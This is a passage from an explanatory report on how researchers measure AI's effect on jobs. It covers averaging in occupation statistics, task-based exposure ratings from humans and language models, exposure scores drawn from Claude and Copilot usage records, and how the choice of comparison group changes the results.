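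Pooling makes a sudden change look gradual. Suppose an occupation loses 30% of its jobs in a single year, and the published figure is a simple three-year average:

| Year | Actual jobs | Three-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 90,000 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 70,000 | 70,000 |

The published figures show a steady loss of 10,000 jobs a year, although all the losses happened in year 2. Comparing years 1 and 4 gives the correct total loss but not its date. If the jobs had returned in year 3, the average would have stayed at 90,000 for three years, and the fall would never have appeared larger than 10%. OEWS is therefore useful for checking the size of a lasting change, but not for testing whether it began when a particular AI product came out.

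### Outsourced work in industry data

The monthly employer survey is faster, but it sorts jobs by the employer's industry. When a company contracts out work, the jobs move to another industry even if the tasks stay the same. According to CRS, American manufacturers moved so many production jobs to staffing companies in the 1990s that production employment in manufacturing rose or fell depending on whether those jobs were included.

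Coding is also heavily outsourced. More than 30% of coders work in computer systems design and related services, an industry that includes many IT contractors. If a bank replaces 20 contract coders with AI, the loss is counted in that industry, not in banking. If the bank instead dismisses 20 of its own coders and hires a contractor that adds 20, banking loses 20 jobs although the total number of coders is unchanged.

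Researchers often use the official "information" sector to represent technology companies, but it does not include computer systems design. A study of that sector would therefore miss many of the coders most likely to lose work when clients adopt AI.

### Narrow and broad groups

A narrow occupation can reveal a change early. If AI first replaces people who mainly turn designs into code, programmers are the right group to watch, and counting them together with developers, a group five times as large, would hide their losses. The 130,000 programming jobs lost were 27.5% of all programming jobs but less than 0.1% of total US employment. However, a narrow occupation would show the same fall if employers or analysts started using a different name for the same jobs.

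Counting a broader group of occupations avoids that problem when the group includes both job titles. Retitling programmers as developers does not change Crane and Soto's total, so the slowdown they found is better evidence of a real change than the fall in programmers alone. The slowdown is also much smaller than that fall, because the group includes people whose work AI may have changed very little.

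People can still leave the broader group by changing job title. A senior coder who now supervises AI tools might become a computer and information systems manager, an occupation just below the cut-off. Such moves could not explain most of the slowdown on their own. Three percent of 5.8 million coders is about 170,000 people a year, and there were only about 760,000 such managers in 2022, so their number would have had to grow by more than a fifth every year to account for the missing coders.

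Coders moving into several neighbouring occupations could explain more of the slowdown. Crane and Soto use a group that is a quarter larger and includes these managers and some engineers. If AI had no effect on the added occupations and no coders moved into them, the larger group alone should shrink the estimated slowdown from 3.2 points to about 2.6. The estimate instead falls to 1.9. The extra drop would be expected if some coders had become managers or engineers, but with a standard error of 1.1 points it could easily be chance.

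## Exposure scores built from task ratings

After sorting jobs into occupations, researchers have to decide which occupations are exposed to AI. Many use the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which estimate how much large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, could speed up each occupation's tasks. Three of the paper's four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes the models they were rating.

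The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues uses these ratings, and BLS draws on them for its exposure categories. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of working conditions, also takes its main exposure measure from them. Lund, Euyang and colleagues warn in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) that policy studies keep reusing the ratings without always mentioning the limitations the original researchers described.

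### From tasks to a score

Eloundou and colleagues start from O*NET, which lists about 19,000 tasks. For each task, a rater judges whether access to a language model could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs, without lowering the quality of the result. The rater then puts the task in one of four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A language model would not halve the time, or would lower quality | Cleaning or repairing faulty equipment |
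| E1 | A chatbot alone could halve the time | Translating a text |
| E2 | A chatbot alone might not, but additional software built on the model could | Suggesting live replies to customer service agents |
| E3 | A model that can also view and create images would save significant time | Reading text from PDFs |

An occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks. E1 tasks count as 1 and E0 tasks as 0. E2 and E3 tasks get a credit between 0 and 1, the integration weight:

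score = share of work in E1 + integration weight × share of work in E2 or E3

Eloundou and colleagues report scores at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and mostly use 0.5. In an invented example, a support agent divides her time between four tasks:

| Task | Class | Share of time | O*NET label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to routine emails | E1 | 15% | Core |
| Updating help pages | E1 | 5% | Supplemental |
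| Answering questions about orders, using company records | E2 | 50% | Core |
| Helping customers in person at a service desk | E0 | 30% | Core |

If a worker spends 20% of her time on E1 tasks and 50% on E2 tasks, her occupation scores 0.20 when E2 tasks have a weight of 0, 0.45 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.70 at a weight of 1. If a researcher counts occupations above 0.5 as highly exposed, this one qualifies at any weight above 0.6, because 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.50.

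The score also depends on how researchers average the tasks. The example uses shares of time, but Eloundou and colleagues count each core task twice as much as a supplemental one. At an integration weight of 0.5, their method would give the agent's occupation a score of (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) ÷ 7 = 0.57, which is above the cut-off. They acknowledge that ignoring how important each task is produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

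They also call the 50% time saving "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it because raters would find it easy to interpret. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) test a similar rubric on British jobs in *Nine Raters, One Index*. Raising the required saving from 25% to 50% cuts the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29% to 4%. The order of the jobs hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship).

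### Human raters and GPT-4

Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of ratings from people and another from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The people were the researchers and contractors who had experience reviewing AI output. They knew language models well, but not necessarily the jobs.

The human raters mostly judged general activities without seeing which occupations they belonged to. One activity, carrying out sales or other financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques in person and an online merchant emailing confirmations. GPT-4 rated each task together with its occupation.

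People and GPT-4 put 65.6% of tasks in the same class. Their agreement was weakest on direct exposure (E1). They agreed on whether a task belonged in E1 in 80.8% of cases, but each put only about 15% of tasks there, so assigning that share at random would have produced agreement in about 75% of cases. The average occupation still scored 0.14 at a weight of 0 with either set of ratings, so averages can be similar even when raters disagree about many individual tasks.

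### Credit for software that nobody has built

An E2 rating means that someone could build software to halve the time a task takes, even if that software doesn't exist yet. The integration weight determines how much of this potential counts as exposure now.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, use GPT-4's 2023 ratings and employment figures from May 2021 to count US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 under different weights. The count is 5.5 million (4% of workers) at a weight of 0, 36.2 million (28%) at 0.5, and 74.1 million (57%) at 1. It rises steeply because GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3 and only 13.5% in E1.

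Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because the choice depends on how much unrealised potential a researcher wants to count. Henseke and colleagues estimate a weight for the narrower purpose of predicting which British workers report using AI. With their main rating model, exposure that needs extra software or image tools counts about a third as much as direct exposure, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a weight of 0.5.

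Both positions are reasonable, because a weight that predicts current use may not be right for other questions. Researchers studying jobs already lost have good reason to use a low weight, since software that nobody has built cannot have displaced anyone. A government planning ten years of training could justify a higher one. Both should report their results at several weights.

The line between E1 and E2 has also moved since 2023. The original rubric describes a model that can take in about 2,000 words and has no information about the past year's events unless the user supplies it. The rubric therefore puts summarising longer documents and looking up recent facts in E2. Ordinary chatbots can now do both, so some tasks that got half credit in 2023 would probably get full credit today.

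### Seven models with more information

Mouchel and colleagues also produce new ratings, using seven models that anyone can download and run. They keep the halved-time test and the four classes but assume a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. They weight each task by the estimated share of working time it takes.

Each model rates about 18,800 combinations of task and occupation twice. In one round it sees little more than the rubric, the task and a description of the occupation. In the other it also gets what the researchers call context:

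- relevant passages from news articles and research abstracts;
- six facts about working conditions in the occupation, such as how often people talk face to face;
- instructions to split the task into parts and base the rating on the part that takes up most of the time.

The last instruction stops a small part of a task from determining the whole task's rating. If a nurse spends 50 minutes treating a patient and 10 minutes writing notes, AI that writes the notes instantly saves only a sixth of the time, so the task belongs in E0.

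Adding context lowers the average task score from 0.465 to 0.311 at a weight of 0.5. The number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. Both rounds used the same models and rubric, so the fall comes from the context. The researchers added all three parts of the context at once, so they can't tell which one mattered.

They also produce a version that combines the seven models' ratings to fit records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This gives about half the total weight to the model with the lowest ratings. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations above 0.5:

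| Integration weight | GPT-4 ratings from 2023 | Seven models with context | Seven models with context, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

At a weight of 0.5, the first two columns are similar, although the ratings behind them differ. Six of the seven newer models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did, while all seven put far fewer in E2 or E3 (12% to 24% of tasks). The newer ratings therefore show more exposure than the 2023 ratings at low weights and less at high weights.

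Some occupations move a long way between the 2023 ratings and the version fitted to Claude use:

| Occupation | GPT-4 ratings from 2023 | Seven models with context, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

According to Mouchel and colleagues, the largest falls are in physical work and work that depends on live interaction, while the largest rises are in analysis and document work. A low score does not make a job safe. For example, a court reporter can't follow a two-hour hearing in one hour, however good the software is, so the task can fail the halved-time test. But a court that trusted automatic transcription might not need the reporter at all.

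The newer ratings separate physical from non-physical tasks better than the 2023 ratings do. If one task of each kind is picked at random, the 2023 ratings give the non-physical task the higher score 81.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The seven models' ratings, before any fitting to Claude use, do so 91.5% of the time without context and 88.5% with it. Context changes the level of exposure in the models' ratings but does not improve how they rank tasks on this test.

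The newer scores are also open to doubt. No outside group has checked the ratings, and the seven models are fairly small but judge what larger systems can do. The news and research passages also cover office work much better than physical work. The fitted version rates 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use as unexposed. Mouchel and colleagues explain that most of these 304 tasks include some drafting or documentation but consist mainly of other work. AI can help with such a task without halving the time it takes.

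### When the rater changes

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) have three newer models apply the 2023 rubric to the same tasks, so only the rater changes. Average exposure is 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, and agreement is as low as 57%.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports average exposure scores ranging from 0.14 to 0.51 across the three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), instead gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. It is safer to read the figures as average scores, because the working paper's abstract describes the 3.6-fold gap as a difference in average exposure.

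Ratings of a single occupation can differ even more. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 rated them just over 50% and Claude 80%.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the line between E1 and E2. If a rater assumes that a chatbot can already look up a customer's order, half of the support agent's work moves from E2 to E1. At an integration weight of 0.5, her occupation's score then rises from 0.45 to 0.70, although her job has not changed. Lund and colleagues report that disagreements in the NBER study were largest for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

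Yin and colleagues also use each model's scores to estimate AI's effects on the labour market, by comparing changes over time between more and less exposed people and places. The estimated effects on individuals are up to 2.4 times as large with one model's scores as with another's. The estimated effect on counties is negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but positive and not statistically significant with another's.

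Some of the 2.4-fold gap could reflect differences in the scale of the scores. Suppose employment in an exposed occupation grows by 4 percentage points less than in an unexposed one. If one rater scores the two occupations 0.6 and 0.2, the estimated effect is −4 ÷ 0.4, or −10 points per unit of exposure. If another rater scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the same employment data give −4 ÷ 0.8, or −5 points. Researchers can remove this problem by putting all scores on a common scale, as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* does.

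A difference in scale can't explain the county result, because stretching or shrinking all the scores never turns a negative estimate into a positive one. The raters must also have differed in which occupations they considered more exposed, or by how much. The positive estimate is not statistically significant, so it is compatible with no effect, and perhaps with a small loss. Whether the study finds evidence of harm therefore depends on the rater, but neither result shows that AI creates jobs.

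### Whether AI can rate its own reach

Yin and her co-authors also object to asking AI to rate AI at all. In *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a Northwestern University article about the study, they call the approach circular: "The technology being studied serves as the instrument that measures its own reach."

The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's labour agency, points out that a model that rates tasks may overestimate what AI can do because its training text is full of optimistic claims. Ratings are also hard to compare over time, because higher scores from a newer model could mean either that AI has improved or that the new model rates more generously. The 2023 rubric makes comparison harder still, because raters must consider OpenAI's most powerful model, which changes every year, while the rubric lists limits that no longer apply.

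Using human raters avoids the circularity, but people also make mistakes about what AI can do and about jobs they have never done. Eloundou and colleagues treat neither set of ratings as the truth.

The main defence of AI ratings is that different models' ratings agree much more on which jobs are more exposed than on how exposed they are. Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. One model gives fewer than 0.1% of British jobs an exposure score above 0.5, while another gives 38% of them a score that high. But the rank correlations between pairs of models range from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81. Other studies also find fairly consistent ratings. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, which uses a different rubric, reports correlations of 0.965 and 0.971 between its main model's scores and those of two other models. *The Pulse Beneath the Job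 Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, puts the reliability of a single model's exposure ratings at 0.81 out of 1.

These results conflict with Yin's statement in the Northwestern article that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". The rubric may explain much of the difference. Yin and colleagues use the original 2023 rubric, which makes a rater choose a single class for each task. Henseke and colleagues let models divide a task between classes, for example 60% E1 and 40% E2, so a borderline case changes the score less. When they had a model use both rubrics, its two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.57, which is lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models using the new rubric.

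Even when two models' scores have a rank correlation of 0.81, about a third of the items in one model's top fifth would fall outside the other's, if scores roughly follow a bell curve. Studies that compare exposure quintiles would therefore have somewhat different jobs in the most exposed group, depending on which model's scores they used.

The choice of rating model affects the results of some studies more than others. Henseke and colleagues find that pay has grown more slowly in exposed British occupations since 2022 whichever of the nine models they use, although this trend began before ChatGPT. Their results for job advertisements are less stable. Once they allow for how easily people can do each job from home, advertisements rise significantly in exposed occupations under seven models' ratings and fall slightly under the other two.

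In the British study, averaging the ratings of all nine models raises the reliability of the ranking to 0.96, from 0.75 for one model. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. Their training data probably includes many of the same articles about which jobs AI threatens, so their ratings could agree and still be wrong. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect shared errors.

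*Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a column from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, says that exposure scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture". That is fair for counts of highly exposed workers, which depend on the rater, the time threshold and the integration weight. It is too harsh for broad rankings, because every model in the British study rates professional and managerial jobs well above manual ones. Finer rankings deserve less trust, especially at low integration weights. The rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the version Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude use is 0.92 at a weight of 0.5, but only 0.54 at a weight of 0.

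### Why exposure is not displacement

Even a perfect exposure score would not predict job losses. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. The ILO brief states that exposure measures "cannot be interpreted as predictions of job displacement".

A score is not a share of jobs, because a task can count in full when AI only halves the time it takes. Suppose everyone in a support team of 100 divides their time like the agent in the example. If AI exactly halves the time for E1 tasks, which take up 20% of working time, it saves 10% of the labour, and 90 people can do the same work. If the company also builds software that halves the time for E2 tasks, the saving rises to 35%, half of the 70% of working time that E1 and E2 tasks take up together, and the team needs 65 people. At an integration weight of 1, the occupation scores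 0.70, which is twice the share of labour saved.

Demand may also grow, since customers may want more of a service when AI makes it cheaper or faster. If the number of queries rises by 54%, the company needs 100 people again even with the new software (65 × 1.54 ≈ 100). Bessen explains the growing number of software developers in the same way. Growth on this scale is far from certain in customer support, since people contact a company only when they need something from it. An exposure score contains no information about demand, so it can't show in which occupations demand will grow.

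Displacement also depends on how employers bundle tasks into jobs. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over most of an operator's job, with software that files expense reports for academic economists. The economists can spend the time they save on research, so demand for them may fall only a little or even rise.

An average score can hide this difference. At an integration weight of 0.5, an occupation scores 0.45 if 45% of its work is in E1 and the rest is in E0, or if 90% is in E2 and the rest is in E0. In the first case, workers still have many tasks that AI does not speed up, while in the second, nearly all their work could change once the software exists. BLS warns that its sources treat tasks as independent and ignore bottlenecks. If the support agent's employer still needs someone at the service desk all day, it can't cut the job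 just because AI answers the emails.

Adoption may lag behind what is technically possible. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a national US survey to show that in most occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in use. Clerical and administrative workers in particular use AI less than their jobs' scores would predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance rules, data privacy and modest technical skills may hold these workers back.

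The ILO notes that exposure measures also leave out wages and the price of adopting AI, so they may rate a task as exposed because it is technically easy to automate, even where wages are too low to make automating it worthwhile.

Exposure can still be relevant to job loss. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) finds that between 2010 and 2023 demand for labour fell in tasks more exposed to AI. However, its measure of exposure varies by company and year, unlike a fixed score for each occupation, and most of that period came before ChatGPT.

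A low exposure score doesn't rule out displacement. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who cleaned typebars and replaced springs. No machine took over these tasks, but the mechanics lost their work when offices replaced typewriters with computers.

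## Exposure scores built from records of AI use, and how far scores agree

Another kind of exposure score starts from what people ask AI to do. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published data on the use of Claude in a series called the Economic Index. Microsoft's score is based on about 200,000 conversations people had with its Copilot assistant in 2024. These records show real use, so researchers don't have to guess what AI could do. But the conversations aren't labeled by occupation, and one company's users are not a representative sample of the workforce.

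### From conversations to occupations

Crane and Soto explain that Anthropic has Claude read users' queries and choose the O*NET task that fits each one best. An occupation's measured use is the total use across its tasks. Microsoft can match one conversation to several of O*NET's broader work activities, and it classifies the user's goal separately from the AI's action. If a customer asks Copilot how to return a parcel, her goal is to get information, but Copilot is doing what a support agent would do.

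The number of conversations about a task does not show how many workers use AI for it. Bick and colleagues split the number into three parts, roughly as follows:

conversations = people who do the task × share who use AI for it × conversations per user

Suppose 1,000 people write code and 4,000 write reports, and half of each group use AI for the task. If each coder who uses AI has eight conversations and each report writer who uses it has one, coding accounts for 4,000 conversations and reports for 2,000. Coding looks twice as exposed, although the same share of people use AI for both tasks.

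Matching conversations to tasks adds further errors. Bick and colleagues compare three companies' records with their own survey of which job tasks workers use AI for. The table shows the most common task in each company's records.

| Product | Largest task | Share of the product's use | Share of AI use in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Editing written materials | 15.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude | Designing computer systems or applications | 16.7% | 2.0% |
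| Copilot | Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 23.2% | 0.5% |

Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a task. Many others edit, but O*NET treats it as part of a larger task, such as drafting legal documents. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a contract, a classifier that doesn't know her occupation may label the request as editing, and her use then counts toward other occupations' scores. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation scores built this way are probably inaccurate.

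The survey also has limits, because it shows workers only the ten most important tasks for their occupation and misses AI that people use without noticing. The correlation between any two of the four sources is below 0.4, but this understates how far they agree. A single task accounts for at least half of the total squared difference between the survey and each company's records. Rank correlations, which depend less on a few very large tasks, range from 0.35 to 0.69.

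### Anthropic's 2026 formula

Anthropic's newer score, called observed exposure, does not simply count conversations. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combine records of Claude use from August and November 2025 with the 2023 task ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula for a task, which in words is:

task score = enough use (0 or 1) × rated feasible (0 or 1) × automation weight (0.5 to 1)

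A task has enough use if it has at least 100 work-related observations, about 0.0025% of traffic. It counts as feasible if its 2023 rating is at least 0.5. This excludes only tasks in class E0, which raters thought a language model could not speed up enough. The automation weight is 1 if people use Claude only to automate the task and 0.5 if they use it only for assistance. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long each takes.

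An example with the invented support agent and invented usage figures illustrates this. It assumes that the automation weight rises in proportion to the automated share of use.

| Task | Share of time | Recorded uses | 2023 class | Automation weight | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine emails | 15% | 5,000 | E1 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Help pages | 5% | 80 | E1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Questions about orders | 50% | 2,000 | E2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
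| Service desk | 30% | 150 | E0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Her occupation scores 0.55. The help pages add nothing because they are 20 uses short of the minimum, and the emails would add the same amount with 100 uses as with 5,000. The score therefore shows whether use has passed a low threshold, not how common that use is.

In Anthropic's data on observed exposure, computer programmers score highest at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, are in occupations that score zero. Observed exposure for computer and mathematical occupations as a group is 33%, compared with 94% in the 2023 ratings.

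### A score that contains the ratings it might check

Anthropic's score draws on records of use, but it can't fairly check the 2023 ratings, because its feasibility filter gives zero to any task that the raters put in E0, however often people use Claude for it. The agent's service desk work has 150 recorded uses, enough to pass the minimum. Without the filter, that work would add 0.15 to her occupation's score, bringing it to 0.70.

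Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched score above zero. If one task with a positive score and one with a zero are picked at random, the task with the positive score has the higher 2023 rating about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Among tasks that pass the filter, the figure is only 54%, where chance would give 50%. The ratings' apparent success therefore comes mostly from separating E0 tasks from the rest, a split that the formula itself imposes.

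Still, Massenkoff and McCrory find that 97% of all recorded Claude use falls on tasks that the 2023 ratings call feasible, a figure that does not depend on the filter. The ratings seem good at identifying tasks that people would hardly use a chatbot for, but poor at showing which of the remaining tasks people already use Claude for.

The many zeros are also hard to interpret. Authorising drug refills counts as fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, but Massenkoff and McCrory have not observed Claude doing it. Legal or technical barriers may be preventing the use of AI for this work, or pharmacies may use another company's product. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of lawyers who rely on specialised legal AI services, whose use Anthropic does not observe. A comparison group of occupations that score zero can therefore include workers whose employers use a lot of AI.

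### Automating and assisting uses

To set the automation weight, Anthropic uses an AI model to classify how people work with Claude, based on their conversations. Handing over a whole task counts as automating. If people improve a draft with Claude, ask for an explanation or have their work checked, that counts as assisting. Use through Anthropic's API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, also raises an occupation's score.

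Massenkoff and McCrory give automating uses more weight because they expect those uses to better predict effects on jobs. They acknowledge that how much more weight to give is a judgement call, but report that the ranking of occupations barely changes under many alternative weights.

The classification describes an interaction, not what happens to a job. A worker can automate her routine replies and keep her job, while AI use that only assists workers can lead to job losses if a team that works faster needs fewer people.

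Displacement can lower measured use. If a company dismisses a worker who uses Claude and replaces her with another firm's product, her conversations stop and Anthropic's records show less use in her occupation. Yin and Ogut (2026) conclude in *Who Uses AI?* that usage records measure help to current users better than they measure the replacement of workers.

Comparing records of AI use with a survey of workers can hint at whether AI is replacing them. Customer service representatives rank second on Anthropic's exposure score, and their main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic. Yet only 30% of them use generative AI at work in the survey by Bick and colleagues, about half the rate that their task ratings predict. Both can be true if companies are automating the work without giving representatives the tools. Replacing representatives with AI would produce this pattern, but so would using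 AI to answer queries they never had time for.

### When only the platform changes

Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations make up 32.3% of conversations in the consumer version of Claude and 51.7% of its enterprise use, according to Yin and Ogut. These occupations employ only 3.4% of American workers. Food preparation and serving employs 8.8% but accounts for 0.7% of consumer conversations. The computing group therefore has about 120 times as many consumer conversations per worker as the food group. In a December 2024 survey, however, computing workers were only about four times as likely to use generative AI at work as workers in food and other personal services.

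Some of this gap reflects real differences in use, since a programmer may have dozens of conversations a day. But some of it is bias from who chooses Claude and from how conversations are matched to occupations. For example, a student's conversation about a program for a course is counted as a programmer's, because the records show the task but not the user's job.

Yin and Ogut test how much the choice of platform matters by running the same analysis with ten exposure scores. They use 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024 and estimate how employment and wages changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, so that scores with different scales can be compared.

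| Exposure score | Employment (percentage points) | Weekly wages |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 score | −0.14 | −0.36% |
| Claude consumer use, first release | −0.12 | −0.45% |
| Claude consumer use, February 2026 | −0.22 | −0.32% |
| Claude enterprise use, February 2026 | −0.15 | −0.17% |
| Copilot score | −0.19 | +0.01% |
| Anthropic's 2026 score, reweighted | −0.01 | +0.20% |
| Copilot score, reweighted | −0.11 | −0.68% |

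Without the two reweighted scores, the largest employment estimate is 1.9 times the smallest. Wage estimates range from a fall of 0.75% (with a score not shown here) to no change. Some of this variation may arise because the scores cover different occupations, which leaves between 8.6 million and 12.3 million usable records, depending on the score.

Estimates based on the consumer data also depend on which release is used. All the employment data end in 2024, so the increase from 0.12 to 0.22 points cannot mean that AI's effect grew between the two releases. The estimate changed because the occupations were ranked differently, with 42% moving to a different quarter of the ranking. The direction of the change also depends on how the score uses the data. When Yin and Ogut apply a version of Anthropic's formula to each release, the estimated fall in employment shrinks from 0.11 points to 0.08.

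Yin and Ogut also use this formula to compare consumer and enterprise use of Claude. The employment estimates are negative for consumer use and positive for enterprise use in all three releases that separate the two. Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to the different users, since the AI models and the matching method are the same. But companies may also use Claude for different tasks, and none of the positive estimates is statistically significant. The scores in the table that are based directly on conversation shares give negative estimates for both types of use.

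To correct for the mix of users, Yin and Ogut reweight the scores:

reweighted score = score × (occupation's share of employment ÷ its share of conversations)

Reweighting shrinks the employment estimate by 93% for Anthropic's score and by 42% for Copilot's. But it also makes scores depend on the size of an occupation. If two occupations have the same score and the same number of conversations, but one employs ten times as many people, the larger one's reweighted score is ten times as high, although its tasks are no more exposed. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, which are all very large occupations, move to the top of the ranking. The wage results are also erratic. Reweighting turns a fall in wages into a rise for Anthropic's score, and produces a fall for Copilot's where there was none. The differences between platforms are therefore stronger evidence that there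 is a problem than the reweighted figures are of how large it is.

None of these estimates reliably measures AI's effect on jobs. With six of the ten scores, employment in more exposed occupations was already following a different trend from employment in less exposed ones before 2022. The study is more useful for showing that results could differ noticeably depending on which platform's data a researcher uses.

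### Two scores and two top fifths

Crane and Soto check whether the 2023 ratings and the first release of Anthropic's data put the same workers in the most exposed fifth. That release came before the 2026 formula and its filter. The table shows shares of US private employment.

| | Top fifth by 2023 ratings | Not in top fifth by 2023 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by Claude use | 10.0% | 8.8% |
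| Not in top fifth by Claude use | 9.9% | 71.2% |

The two scores agree on whether a job is in the top fifth for 81% of employment, mostly because the majority of jobs are in neither score's top fifth. Only about half the workers in each score's top fifth are also in the other's. This overlap is 10.0% of employment, compared with the roughly 3.7% expected if the scores were unrelated, so the scores are related to some extent. The top groups are not exactly 20% of employment because occupations can't be split.

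How much the disagreement matters depends on where jobs are disappearing. Suppose employment falls by 8% in one of the three flagged groups and stays the same everywhere else:

| Where employment falls by 8% | Fall in top fifth by 2023 ratings | Fall in top fifth by Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that both scores flag | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Jobs that only the ratings flag | 4.0% | 0% |
| Jobs that only Claude use flags | 0% | 3.7% |

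In the first case, switching scores barely changes the result, so a researcher may conclude that the choice doesn't matter. In the other two, the choice of score determines whether the researcher finds any effect. Researchers could tell these cases apart by reporting results separately for jobs that both scores rate as exposed and jobs that only one does.

### When agreement means something

Some conclusions hold across different scores. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's finding that unemployment had not risen more among exposed workers mostly held with the other scores they tried. Using Anthropic's score, Massenkoff and McCrory similarly found no statistically significant change since ChatGPT's release in the unemployment gap between the most exposed quarter of workers and those in occupations that score zero. They also found no rise when they moved the cut-off for the exposed group anywhere from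 the top half to the top 5%.

This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two studies share much of their method. Both use the household survey, which does not assign an occupation to people who have never worked. Massenkoff and McCrory also use Eckhardt and Goldschlag's crosswalk to match occupations. If either the survey or the crosswalk misses displaced workers, both studies will miss them. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so they could miss smaller effects.

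Their result for young workers has better support. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in exposed occupations has been about 14% lower than in 2022, though this is barely statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find weaker hiring of young workers, and they use payroll records instead of a household survey, so an error in one source of employment data would not affect the other. The exposure scores are less independent, because both Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Anthropic's formula draw on the 2023 ratings.

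Other conclusions depend on which measure of exposure is used. Massenkoff and McCrory find that BLS projects slightly slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure, and treat this as some validation of their score. Yin and Ogut repeat the comparison with other measures. They find that an exposure one standard deviation higher is associated with projected ten-year growth that is 0.70 percentage points lower with Anthropic's score, 1.50 points lower with Copilot's, and 1.67 points higher with workers' own reports of AI use. The growth figures are forecasts, so even a consistent result would not have shown that AI was displacing anyone.

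Agreement between scores is more convincing when their errors have different sources, and workers who report their AI use in a survey have probably never seen the 2023 ratings. Across occupations, Bick and colleagues find that the correlation between the ratings and reported use is 0.21 at an integration weight of 0, 0.63 at 0.5 and 0.70 at 1. No platform-based score that Yin and Ogut test has a correlation above 0.41 with workers' reports. This comparison is rough because the two studies use different survey rounds and types of correlation, but it suggests that records of actual use are not always a better guide to who uses AI than the 2023 ratings.

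The agreement is strongest for coders. Both scores that Crane and Soto compare put more than 98% of coding employment in the top fifth for exposure, and about 80% of programmers and software developers in the survey by Bick and colleagues use generative AI at work. Crane and Soto chose to study coders partly because of Anthropic's data, but the ratings and the survey do not depend on that choice, so there is little doubt that coders are exposed.

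Even when exposure scores agree, they do not show why employment changed. If technology companies cut jobs because interest rates rose, any score that ranks coders near the top would show exposed workers doing badly, and switching to another such score would not reveal that interest rates were the cause.

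## Comparison groups, baselines and controls

Once researchers have decided which occupations are exposed, they need something to compare them with. The ADP payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues best illustrates how much the comparison matters. Its August 2026 version finds that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers, and reports how this result changes under many other choices.

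### The payroll sample

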